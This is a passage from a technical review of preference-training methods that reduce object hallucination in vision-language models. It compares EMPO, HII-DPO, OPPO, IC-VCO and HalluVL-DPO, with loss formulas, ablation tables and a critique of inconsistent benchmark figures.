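The main test removes the caption and leaves the image in place, so none of this is direct evidence that DPO ignores the image. Ko and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL using C²-DPO with a comparison input that kept the caption but either removed the image or added noise to it. On Object HalBench the rates were 1.6% and 1.7%, about as good as in the main version. On AMBER they were 18.2% and 18.1%, slightly worse than the 17.5% from DPO with captions. They think degrading the image removes the evidence both answers depend on, which weakens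 the comparison. For mDPO, however, comparing a whole image with a degraded one was the more useful of the two additions.

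## Adding rejected images and rejected questions: the EMPO method

mDPO's rejected image is a random crop, which may or may not leave out the thing that the answer describes. Entity-centric Multimodal Preference Optimisation (EMPO) instead edits an object that the question or answer names, so the new image contradicts the answer at a known point. It also adds something that mDPO lacks, a rejected question. EMPO comes from Wu and colleagues, who had traced hallucination to poor matching of image and text and to the language model's own habits. They designed it to turn any instruction dataset into preference data without human labelling.

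### From one instruction item to three comparisons

Suppose an item consists of the kitchen photograph, the question "Where is the cup?" and the answer "The cup is on the counter, next to a woman slicing bread." EMPO keeps all three as the chosen versions and makes a rejected version of each:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the entities in the question and answer, which here are the cup, the counter, the woman and the bread.
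2. An object detector finds them in the photograph.
3. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that can repaint part of a picture, removes or replaces 30% of them. With four entities that means about one, say the cup. The counter is now bare, or a bottle stands where the cup was.
4. CLIP compares the repainted region with the names of the objects, to check that it now looks like a bottle and no longer like a cup.
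5. GPT-4o-mini changes the question at the same point, for example to "Where is the bottle?" A measure of word similarity and a set of rules check that the meaning has changed and the sentence structure has not.
6. The rejected answer comes from POVID or RLAIF-V data. It might put the cup next to a jar of honey.

Removing an object is meant to discourage the model from mentioning absent objects. Replacements are wrong but common objects, so the model can't rely on what a kitchen, for example, usually contains.

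Wu and colleagues checked the edits with CLIP. After replacement, a region's similarity to its new label rose by about 0.6 on average, and more than 90% of regions passed a threshold of 0.5. This is weaker evidence than an independent check would provide, because CLIP was also used for the filtering. But LLaVA's image encoder is also a CLIP model, so LLaVA can probably detect a change that CLIP detects.

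For each item, GPT-4o-mini costs $0.007 and image editing takes 8.3 seconds on one A100 GPU, while human annotation costs about $0.30. Processing the 17,332 POVID items therefore costs roughly $120 in GPT-4o-mini fees and takes roughly five hours on eight GPUs.

Two details are unclear. In the prompt for selecting entities, the share to select is 50% in some lines and 30% in others. Wu and colleagues also say in one place that GPT-4V writes the rejected answers for the POVID items, as in the original dataset, and in another that a vision-language model produces them from the edited image and question. For the RLAIF-V items, LLaVA-1.5 wrote the answers and another vision-language model, MiniCPM-V2.5, ranked them.

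### Three losses and extra weight for entities

Write $r(v,q,y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of answer $y$, given image $v$ and question $q$. With $v'$ for the edited image, $q'$ for the edited question and $y_l$ for the rejected answer, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v',q,y_w)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v,q',y_w)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v,q,y_l)\big)$$

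and EMPO minimises their unweighted sum. The third is ordinary DPO and the first is mDPO's image comparison with a better-chosen image. There is no anchor, although the chosen answer with its own image and question is on the winning side of all three. (The normalising terms fail to cancel in the first two, the same objection that mDPO faces.)

The question loss teaches something different from the image loss, because a model can reduce $\mathcal{L}_q$ without looking at the picture. For example, "The cup is on the counter" is an odd reply to "Where is the bottle?" whatever the photograph shows. Wu and colleagues intend this loss to improve instruction following. In a pilot with 200 POVID items, they found that models often gave the same or nearly the same answer to questions that conflicted in meaning. The editing step has little to change in a request such as "Describe this image in detail",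 which names no entity.

EMPO also gives entity tokens more weight in each log-probability:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v,q) = \sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid v,q,y_{<i})$$

The weight $w_i$ is $\alpha = 0.7$ for the tokens of the selected entities and $1-\alpha = 0.3$ for all others. An entity token therefore counts 2.3 times as much as any other, compared with five times for a corrected token in RLHF-V. If each word of the twelve-word answer is one token and only "cup" is selected, the share of the weight on "cup" rises from 8% to 18%. Because the other tokens have a weight of 0.3, EMPO's $\beta = 0.5$ has the same effect on them as an unweighted $\beta$ of 0.15, which is close to the values other methods use.

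### Results with two sources of answers

Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on both sets of answer pairs, with DPO and with EMPO.

| Training | Answer pairs | Object HalBench, CHAIRs | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 52.3% | 52.7% | 73.5% |
| DPO | POVID | 48.9% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| EMPO | POVID | 38.1% | 49.1% | 82.7% |
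| DPO | RLAIF-V | 19.13% | 36.6% | 76.8% |
| EMPO | RLAIF-V | 7.16% | 25.6% | 82.4% |

EMPO beat DPO on every measure with both datasets. On Object HalBench, though, the choice of answer pairs mattered more than the choice of loss. Replacing POVID's pairs with RLAIF-V's lowered CHAIRs by about 30 points with either loss, whereas replacing DPO with EMPO lowered it by 11 or 12. The two effects were closer in relative terms on RLAIF-V data, where EMPO cut DPO's rate by 63%, about as much as switching from POVID to RLAIF-V data had cut it under DPO (61%). On POVID data, EMPO cut DPO's rate by only 22%.

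The comparison of datasets doesn't control for size, because RLAIF-V supplied 81,342 pairs and POVID 17,332. Training took about 12 hours on RLAIF-V and 4 on POVID. APASI's results improved a great deal with more pairs, so some of the 30 points may come from the number of pairs.

The pattern was reversed on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where the added losses raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points and the source of the answers made almost no difference. mDPO and SymMPO also did much better than DPO on these questions, so comparing images seems especially useful for deciding whether something is present.

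The DPO runs in the table are weaker than the best published results from the same data. Wu and colleagues also list the original RLAIF-V and POVID models, at 8.5% and 40.4% on Object HalBench. EMPO's advantage over these is 1.3 and 2.3 points, or about four and seven answers out of 300. The original models had their own advantages, since RLAIF-V drew new samples from the model in each of four rounds and POVID had a second stage with noisy images. Still, someone who already runs RLAIF-V well should expect a much smaller gain on descriptions than the drop from 19.13% to 7.16% suggests. On yes-or-no questions, EMPO still led RLAIF-V by 5.6 points.

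EMPO also had lower hallucination rates than GPT-4V, whose rates were 13.6% on Object HalBench and 28.1% on MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V had a higher MMHal-Bench score (3.42, compared with 3.21 for EMPO) and slightly higher accuracy on AMBER.

### What each part contributes

Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time, using the RLAIF-V data.

| Version | Object HalBench, CHAIRs | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench score |
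|---|---|---|---|
| full EMPO | 7.16% | 25.6% | 3.21 |
| without the image comparison | 10.8% | 34.4% | 2.78 |
| without the question comparison | 8.5% | 30.9% | 2.96 |
| without the answer comparison | 11.2% | 32.1% | 2.87 |
| without entity weights | 7.45% | 28.1% | 3.12 |
| random questions instead of edited ones | 7.61% | 39.9% | 2.70 |
| DPO (answer comparison only) | 19.13% | 36.6% | 2.70 |

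The most surprising result is that the version without the answer comparison hallucinated much less than DPO, even though it uses no rejected answers. It also did far better than full EMPO trained on POVID data, at 11.2% against 38.1%. RLAIF-V's advantage therefore can't come only from its rejected answers. The chosen answers probably matter too, since LLaVA wrote RLAIF-V's, whereas POVID's are reference answers from the instruction data. RLAIF-V's larger number of items may also explain some of the advantage.

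Removing the question comparison led to only about four more hallucinated answers on Object HalBench and five more on MMHal-Bench, so the evidence that rejected questions help is weak. How they are made may matter, because using random questions from the training set raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate to 39.9%, nine points higher than using no rejected questions. A random question is usually so unrelated to the answer that the model learns very little from telling it apart from the original question. That would explain why random questions don't help, but not why they made results worse. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions and each version was trained once, so chance may account for part of the gap.

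Attention to both image and question should help most when the question is about something that isn't in the picture. Wu and colleagues give one example, the motorcycle without a rider. When asked for the rider's gender, the EMPO version replied that nobody was riding the motorcycle, which LLaVA-RLHF had failed to say.

The entity weights had little effect. Removing them added about one false answer on Object HalBench and two or three on MMHal-Bench. Of the values of $\alpha$ that Wu and colleagues tried, 0.7 gave the lowest hallucination rates on both tests, but they chose it using the same benchmarks they report results on.

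The text of the EMPO paper reports that removing the image, question and answer comparisons raises hallucination by 22.9%, 9.5% and 11.9% respectively. Those percentages don't match the paper's table, which is safer to rely on and shows CHAIRs rising by about 51%, 19% and 56%.

### The 85.9% reduction

EMPO's headline result is an 85.9% reduction in hallucination on Object HalBench, which Wu and colleagues announced in the abstract of June 2025. Their introduction describes it as a reduction relative to DPO, and their results section as a reduction relative to LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training. Only the second is close to what the table implies:

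$$1 - \frac{7.16}{52.3} = 86.3\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{7.16}{19.13} = 62.6\%$$

The remaining discrepancy probably comes from reading the wrong row of the table, which also lists LLaVA-1.5-13B with a CHAIRs of 50.7%. A fall from 50.7% to 7.16% is a reduction of 85.9%. The same mistake would explain why the text gives a 24.8% reduction for POVID data, when the 7-billion-parameter model's figures give 27.2%.

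The introduction also claims a 49.8% reduction on MMHal-Bench relative to DPO, but the table implies a reduction of 30% relative to DPO and 51% relative to the base model.

The version that Wu and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 reports different reductions in its abstract, 80.4% on Object HalBench and 52.6% on MMHal-Bench. If the base model's rate is still 52.3%, a reduction of 80.4% leaves a CHAIRs of about 10.3% rather than 7.16%, so either the final result or the baseline has changed. The published 80.4% is the better figure to quote, but it is not the gain over DPO, which is about 63% according to the earlier table. Repeating the experiment would settle the matter, but in August 2026 the front page of their repository still listed the code and data as forthcoming.

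### Effects on other abilities

EMPO had mixed effects on general tests.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Bench | MME cognition | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| no preference training | 60.6 | 297.5 | 1496.7 |
| DPO | 66.4 | 299.3 | 1356.7 |
| EMPO | 69.3 | 302.8 | 1389.8 |

MME is a benchmark with ten perception tasks and four cognition tasks. Wu and colleagues call the 7% fall in perception slight and conclude that EMPO preserves the model's general understanding. That is generous, because EMPO is meant to ground the model's answers more closely in the image. Perception fell even further with DPO, so EMPO's added loss terms probably didn't cause the drop and may have limited it.

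Wu and colleagues report no coverage scores, so it is unclear whether EMPO's descriptions leave more out.

### Crops, noise, random images and edits

A rejected image should make the chosen answer false without giving the model an easier way to tell the two images apart. Wu and colleagues tested five kinds of rejected image. The table shows each kind for the kitchen photograph and the answer about the cup.

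| Rejected image | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| random training image | another scene, such as a street | almost every word of the answer is wrong, so the model need not check for a cup |
| random crop | a small part of the kitchen | the cup may still be there, and the framing looks unusual |
| noise | the same kitchen, but grainy | the answer is still true, and the damage is obvious |
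| removal | a bare counter where the cup stood | the rest of the answer is still true, and the repainting may leave traces |
| replacement | a bottle where the cup stood | the same as for removal |

Removing or replacing an object in the image gave the lowest hallucination rates, and EMPO uses a mixture of the two. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates to the similarity of the original and edited images, which differ mainly in the changed object.

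Crops performed better in another experiment. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its rejected images on the model's own mistakes. During training, LLaVA-1.5 generates 16 answers to a question, and a language model scores them against the reference answer. A language model then uses a good answer and a bad one to describe the scene that the bad answer implies, and an image generator draws it. If the bad answer is that the cow is in the truck, the rejected image shows a cow in a truck.

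They compared three sources of rejected images using an index that adds up rescaled improvements on five hallucination benchmarks. The index was 10.88 for images generated during training, 9.76 for random crops and 9.23 for images generated beforehand. Accuracy on four general tests changed by a total of +1.44, +0.34 and −0.88 points, respectively. The images generated beforehand did poorly, since they scored below crops that take almost no computation to make. This may be because they show mistakes the model has since stopped making. However, the generated images are all entirely new pictures that differ from the photograph in much more than the mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how well EMPO's local edits work.

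OViP supports EMPO's ablation on another point. Removing the comparison of answers barely lowered the index, from 4.32 to 4.23, while removing the comparison of images lowered it to −2.29, which is worse than no training. These runs are separate from those in the comparison of image sources. Liu and colleagues also found that adding mDPO's anchor increased hallucination with every other combination of losses they tried, so leaving it out may not hurt EMPO.

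### HII-DPO: hiding the object that the model expects

EMPO picks the entities to edit at random, so many of its edits may concern objects that the model would never hallucinate. *HII-DPO* searches for objects that the model does hallucinate. A detector finds an object from one of COCO's 80 categories, the program covers it, and the two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds anything. The model then describes the covered image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the hidden object, the image counts as hallucination-inducing. In a typical case, the model still mentions a sink when describing a bathroom whose sink is covered.

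The main method uses the covered image to provoke a realistic mistake, not as a rejected image. Both answers in a pair describe the covered image, one accurately and one with a hallucinated object, and the loss is ordinary DPO.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HII-DPO reduced CHAIRs on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0%, and the share of AMBER answers with a false object from 35.5% to 13.5%. SENTINEL, which builds its pairs sentence by sentence in much the same way but from ordinary images, scored 5.5% and 14.6%. This gap is small compared with the effect of the detector's confidence threshold. HII-DPO's CHAIRs rose to 7.2% when the threshold was lowered by 0.1 and to 9.3% when it was raised by 0.1. Covering the object once without rechecking gave 9.2%, because parts of the object often remained visible.

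HII-DPO's advantage was much larger on a new benchmark of about 800 images, each with an object covered. All the models used to build the benchmark had hallucinated on these images. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the hidden object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training, 38.8% after SENTINEL's training and 18.8% after HII-DPO's. The test favours HII-DPO because its training images, though from a different collection, were made by the same procedure.

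The same study also tried adding image pairs to SENTINEL's training data, with the original photograph as the chosen image and the covered version as the rejected image in mDPO's sense.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SENTINEL | SENTINEL with covered images as rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, CHAIRs | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| AMBER, answers with a false object | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| hidden object mentioned in a description | 38.8% | 8.6% |
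| VQAv2 accuracy | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| TextVQA accuracy | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| ScienceQA accuracy | 69.2% | 67.9% |
| MM-Vet score | 32.6 | 32.2 |

Hallucination fell sharply and all four general scores fell a little. *HII-DPO* attributes both to the way the loss treats whole answers. For the kitchen photograph with the cup covered, the loss makes the full answer less probable, including the mention of the woman slicing bread, who is still in plain view. A model trained this way can learn to say less whenever something is unclear. This plausibly explains the lower scores, but without coverage figures it is hard to know how much of the extra reduction in hallucination comes from saying less.

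The objection also applies to EMPO's edits, because they change about a third of the entities and leave the rest of the answer true. The entity weights should help by concentrating the loss on "cup", but they barely mattered in EMPO's ablation. No one has measured their effect on coverage.

### Local edits against newly generated pictures

Deng and colleagues, whose IC-VCO method puts both images into one prompt, provide the broadest comparison of rejected images. They started with the data that Liu and colleagues built for SymMPO and made two versions of the contrasting images. An image generator drew new scenes from text for the first version, and an editing model changed a single detail of each photograph for the second.

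QwenVL-Plus plans each edit. If the rejected answer makes a specific mistake, such as mentioning a jar of honey that isn't in the image, the edit usually makes the answer true by adding the honey. Otherwise, the edit contradicts something in the chosen answer. QwenVL-Plus also rewrites the chosen answer to match the new image, changing as few words as possible. Qwen-Image-Edit then edits the image, and QwenVL-Plus checks the result. The process succeeded for 91% of the items and produced 19,453 edited images. Their average CLIP similarity to the originals was 94.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for the generated scenes.

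Edited images gave a higher average over five benchmarks in all twelve comparisons. The gain over generated images is in brackets.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.40 (+0.08) | 66.08 (+1.11) |
| V-DPO | 60.38 (+0.23) | 66.31 (+1.23) |
| S-VCO | 61.41 (+0.60) | 66.34 (+0.34) |
| mDPO | 62.02 (+0.38) | 66.24 (+0.54) |
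| SymMPO | 62.11 (+0.61) | 66.13 (+0.25) |
| IC-VCO | 63.35 (+0.52) | 66.82 (+0.56) |

Most of the gains are around half a point, so their consistency is more convincing than their size. Comparing images doesn't explain all of the improvement, because plain DPO gained more than a point on LLaVA-OneVision without it. The edited dataset also has closer answer pairs, which differ only in the detail that the edit changed.

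The kind of edit seems to affect what the model learns. Of the 19,453 edits, 10,632 concern attributes, 7,993 concern whether something exists, and only 828 concern relations. On the first model, IC-VCO with edited images raised accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions from 80.0% to 82.2% and on its existence questions from 89.0% to 92.7%, but accuracy on relation questions fell from 74.5% to 70.5%. Deng and colleagues suspect that the shortage of relation edits caused the drop, and adding more would be an easy way to test this. EMPO has a similar bias, since removing or replacing objects teaches the model little about where they are.

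### OPPO: a clearer image as well as a worse one

All these methods compare the original image with something worse. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents Oriented Pickup Preference Optimisation (OPPO), which adds a better image. OPPO is motivated by the fact that models often attend to the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer. In one case, a model misread the number on a bus while its attention was on the correct digits.

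To test whether clearer evidence would help, Zou and colleagues stretched each image to enlarge the regions that received the most attention. Without further training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 58.1% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, and from 85.3% to 87.5% on POPE. OPPO is designed to build this gain into the model, so that users don't have to stretch their images.

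Each training item has three views: the enlarged one, $v_+$, the original, $v$, and a noisy one, $v_-$. Writing $\ell(v)$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio given a view, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{views}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(v_+) - \ell(v)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(v) - \ell(v_-)]\big)$$

The original image is rejected in the first term and chosen in the second. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.1$, the best setting in the paper's tests, the two terms' effects on $\ell(v)$ cancel exactly at the start of training. The loss then raises the answer's probability for the enlarged view and lowers it for the noisy one. Any benefit for ordinary images must come from what the model learns about using evidence, or from the other parts of OPPO: ordinary DPO, a term that gives more weight to the words on which the two answers differ, and a term that limits token-by-token drift from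 the reference model.

Zou and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 items from RLAIF-V and TextVQA.

| Model | Training | AMBER, answers with a false object | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 40.4% | 50.1% | 54.7% |
| | mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| | OPPO | 14.9% | 59.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 21.1% | 54.6% | 40.7% |
| | mDPO | 20.8% | 54.7% | 39.2% |
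| | OPPO | 19.2% | 55.8% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | none | 49.7% | 61.1% | 11.3% |
| | mDPO | 28.6% | 57.9% | 8.7% |
| | OPPO | 26.4% | 58.0% | 4.3% |

With LLaVA-1.5, hallucination on AMBER fell by well over half while coverage rose by nine points, so caution is unlikely to explain the drop. With LLaVA-NeXT, however, coverage fell by three points. OPPO made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL, which hallucinated less to begin with.

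The lead over mDPO on LLaVA-1.5 may not come from the method alone. Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated all the preference methods in one pipeline, but mDPO's figures for this model are identical to those in its own paper, where it was trained on VLFeedback. If they are from the same runs, the two methods had different training data. Another method, CHiP, also did better than OPPO on Object HalBench with this model, scoring 25.3%.

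Removing the comparison of views raised LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIRs from 4.3% to 9.0%, so that comparison accounts for most of the gain on that model. Removing both finer text terms raised it only to 5.7%. Oddly, removing just one of them raised it more, to 6.6% or 7.0%, which suggests differences of this size are partly due to chance.

The attention map could also point to the wrong place, in which case OPPO would enlarge something irrelevant. Zou and colleagues found a serious mismatch with the labelled location in about 5.4% of their training images. When they shifted the maps at random, CHAIRs was 7.5%, which is worse than the 4.3% without the shift but better than the base model's 11.3%. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on enlarging the right thing.

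However, OPPO lowered accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a demanding text-reading benchmark with long instructions, from 43.5% to 31.6%. Zou and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the long prompts, which a 7-billion-parameter model may follow less well after training against hallucination. Rejected images are unlikely to be the main cause, because plain DPO, which uses none, lowered accuracy further, to 29.0%.

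## How far hallucination falls, and on which models and errors

The size of a reported reduction, such as EMPO's 85.9%, depends heavily on the starting figure. Two results are comparable only if they come from the same base model, prompts, decoding settings, judge and scoring code. Comparing two losses also requires the same training data. Few published tables meet all these conditions, because researchers often list other teams' results next to their own.

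### Three starting points for one model

Before preference training, the same LLaVA-1.5-7B weights have a CHAIRi of 25.5% according to Wu and colleagues, 15.9% according to Wang and colleagues and 14.39% according to Lee. Part of the difference may come from the test, since Lee ran the original CHAIR scoring on 500 COCO images with one prompt, while the other two teams used Object HalBench, which has 300 images and eight prompts.

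Wu's and Wang's teams name the same benchmark, so the choice of test can't explain the gap between their shares of false object mentions. They report similar shares of answers with a false object, 52.3% and 54.7%. Other teams' figures fall into the same two groups. The RLAIF-V paper by Yu and colleagues reports false objects in 54.5% of answers and 27.8% of mentions, while Alqahtani and colleagues report 53.0% and 15.72%. LLaVA hallucinated in about the same share of answers each time, so the teams probably counted the objects differently.

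In Lee's results, the same captions score 14.39% if every mention counts, but 26.4% if each object counts only once per caption. Counting repeats lowers the rate because captions repeat real objects more often than false ones; the two figures imply about twice as many mentions per real object as per false one. Judging only from these numbers, the higher group of scores probably leaves out repeats and the lower group includes them.

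Mixing the two groups makes a method look better than it is. mDPO lowered CHAIRi from 15.9% to 9.8%, a reduction of 38%. Wu and colleagues list the same 9.8% in a table where the base model has 25.5%, and Zou and colleagues list it in one where the base model has 26.5%. The reduction calculated from those tables would be 62% or 63%.

Copied results can also differ from their source. Wu and colleagues cite the RLAIF-V paper for Object HalBench hallucination rates of 40.4% for POVID and 8.5% for RLAIF-V, but that paper reports 48.1% and 10.5%, perhaps because the figures changed between versions. Using the RLAIF-V paper's figures, EMPO trained on POVID's data beats the original POVID model by 10 percentage points instead of 2.3.

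Model judges add another source of variation. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate before training is 52.7% in Wu and colleagues' table and 63.5% in the RLAIF-V paper. The difference, about ten answers out of 96, is larger than many of the reported improvements on this benchmark.

### Four trained models under one protocol

Lee avoided most of these problems by rerunning the released models with the same prompt, greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next word) and the same scoring program. The CSR method trains a model on its own answers, ranked partly by CLIP.

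| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRi, every mention | False objects, each counted once | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| no preference training | 14.39% | 26.4% | 7.50% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 7.4% | 3.04% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 7.3% | 3.12% |
| CSR | 5.49% | 11.4% | 4.41% |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 21.5% | 6.61% |

The reductions in CHAIRi range from 16% for HA-DPO to 76% for RLAIF-V. On AMBER they are smaller, from 12% to 59%. The ranking is almost the same however the objects are counted, so the choice of counting rule matters much less when every model is scored by the same rule. All four trained models also name fewer of the objects that are in the image. Because their training data differ, the table can't show which loss is best.

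POVID did much worse in this evaluation than in its own paper. Zhou and colleagues had reported a 57% fall in CHAIRi, from 12.7% to 5.4%. With the released model, Lee found an improvement of only 0.72 points, or about 5%. A software difference is unlikely to be the reason, because POVID passed Lee's checks against the original LLaVA code. RLAIF-V was the only model in the table that did not fully pass, and switching implementations changed its results by less than half a point.

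### Does training help newer models as much?

Many newer models have overtaken LLaVA-1.5. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 open models released since February 2025 that answer in text about images, eight of them from 2026. Preference researchers have been slow to adopt newer models. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) trained only the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used the same two plus Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

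The fairest way to judge transfer is to compare results from teams that trained both LLaVA-1.5-7B and a newer model with the same method. The table gives the relative reduction in hallucination in each case. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of these methods, HalluVL-DPO, which is designed mainly for questions that assume something false.

| Method | Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Newer model |
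|---|---|---|---|
| C²-DPO | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 91% | Qwen2-VL-2B: 90% |
| HalluVL-DPO | CHAIRs | 77% | Qwen2-VL-7B: 38% |
| DA-DPO | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 27% | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: 32% |
| MA-SAE labels | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 65% | InternVL3-8B: 22% |
| OPPO | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 47% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 12% |
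| ViPSy | average of five hallucination scores | 85% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 14%; InternVL3.5-8B: 22% |

Training still reduced hallucination by about a third or more in the first three newer models in the table, which are from 2024. *MCM-DPO* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.6, also from 2024. The share of the model's AMBER answers that contained a false object fell by 42.6%, to 27.9%, without a loss of coverage. The other newer models in the table are from 2025, and their hallucination fell by between 12% and 22%. Ordinary DPO had an even smaller effect on Qwen2.5-VL in Zou and colleagues' tests, lowering its Object HalBench rate from 40.7% to 38.5%.

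Having fewer mistakes left to remove does not by itself explain the smaller improvements in the 2025 models, because 40.7% is not a low rate, and Qwen2-VL-2B improved by 90% from a starting rate of 16.1%. Unsuitable training data could explain OPPO's small effect on Qwen2.5-VL, since OPPO's pairs came from older datasets, but not ViPSy's small effect, since ViPSy built its pairs from the model's own descriptions. The two groups of models were also trained with different methods, which may partly explain the trend.

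The evidence is mixed on whether preference data made for one model can be reused for another. Khayatan and colleagues found that pairs generated with LLaVA-1.5 largely worked for Qwen2-VL, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues, who developed the rubric method, trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on MMPR, the dataset made for InternVL models, and found that DPO converged slowly. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, as OPA-DPO does, gave a lower final loss.

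The rubric method itself worked better on Qwen3-VL, a model from September 2025. On the developers' own broad benchmark, the average score rose from 59.5 to 61.0 and the perception score from 56.3 to 62.8, so preference training can still improve image perception in a fairly recent model. The benchmark doesn't give a hallucination rate, so this result can't be compared with those for LLaVA.

### Preference stages in released models

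The gains may also be smaller because newer models have had preference training before release. Yu and colleagues call DPO a common way to align vision-language models and cite the technical reports of InternVL3.5, MiMo-VL, Keye-VL 1.5 and Qwen3-VL. If this training has already removed the easiest mistakes, another round would have fewer errors to correct.

These citations don't show how much a preference stage reduces hallucination, because that would require testing the same model immediately before and after the stage. The closest example is the earlier experiment with mixed preference optimisation on InternVL2-8B, which improved the model's mathematical reasoning far more than its MMHal-Bench score. Developers may therefore value a preference stage more for reasoning than for grounding.

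### Errors other than false objects

The human check of RLAIF-V showed that false objects can fall sharply while overall hallucination falls much less. The RLAIF-V paper also gives both rates for other 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers with a false object (Object HalBench) | Answers with any hallucination (human check) |
|---|---|---|
| no preference training | 54.5% | 67.1% |
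| POVID | 48.1% | 67.8% |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | 53.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| RLAIF-V, best of 32 answers | 6.8% | 39.7% |

POVID and HA-DPO also did worse on the human check, though it covers too few answers for differences of a few points to mean much. The result in the last row required extra computation after training. The model writes 32 answers, and the final answer is the one whose probability, averaged over its tokens, rose most with training. About two in five of these final answers still contain a hallucination.

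### HalluScope: questions with a false premise

Users often ask questions that contain a false premise. If someone asks "What colour is the chair?" about a room that has no chair, a model that answers "brown" has accepted the premise. Khayatan and colleagues built the HalluScope benchmark to compare this cause of hallucination with others.

For each COCO photograph, their program finds an absent object that would fit the scene. It first measures how strongly each pair of objects goes together:

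$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often the two objects appear in the same image. The score is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. The program adds up each candidate's scores with all the objects in the photograph and takes the highest-ranked candidate that is absent. An object detector, backed by a vision-language model in doubtful cases, checks that it really is absent. For a baseball scene, it picked a baseball cap.

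Each photograph comes with four questions. Three are about whether an object is present: one that is (a baseball bat), an unrelated one that isn't (a statue), and the plausible one that isn't (the cap). The fourth is worded as if the plausible object were present, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" HalluScope has two sets of 3,000 images, whose lists of objects come from different sources. These results are for the set based on COCO's labels.

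| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

Poor perception is not the main cause of these errors. When asked directly, LLaVA correctly denied the plausible object in 54.6% of the images, but it rejected the false premise in only 6.3%. So in at least 48% of the images, it answered the direct question correctly and still accepted the false premise. The same calculation gives at least 23% for InternVL3.5, so newer models have this weakness too.

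### HalluVL-DPO: training against false premises

HalluVL-DPO trains on preference pairs about computer-generated images. The model being trained writes most of the answers, using a correct hint about what is in the image for the chosen answer and an incorrect hint for the rejected one. Some prompts contain a true or false premise, while others ask directly about objects or request a description. For some prompts with a true premise, another language model writes a rejected answer that gives an object in the image the wrong attribute.

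One version also weights each pair by how clearly its answers differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r_w - r_l]\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. A language model sets $w$ to 1 for near-paraphrases, 2 for a moderate difference and 3 for a clear contrast, such as one answer denying that the object exists and the other describing it. Unlike DA-DPO's multiplier, $w$ is outside $\sigma$, so at the same margin a pair with a weight of 3 always has three times the influence of a pair with a weight of 1.

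Khayatan and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs and compared the result with Antidote, an earlier DPO method for false premises. They used a second benchmark, CP-Bench, which tests true premises as well as false ones.

| Model | Training | HalluScope: plausible absent object | HalluScope: false premise | CP-Bench: false premise | CP-Bench: true premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 58.5% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 100% |
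| | Antidote, tuned | 53.9% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 76.5% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| | HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 81.3% | 84.7% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 85.3% | 58.0% | 19.2% | 88.0% |
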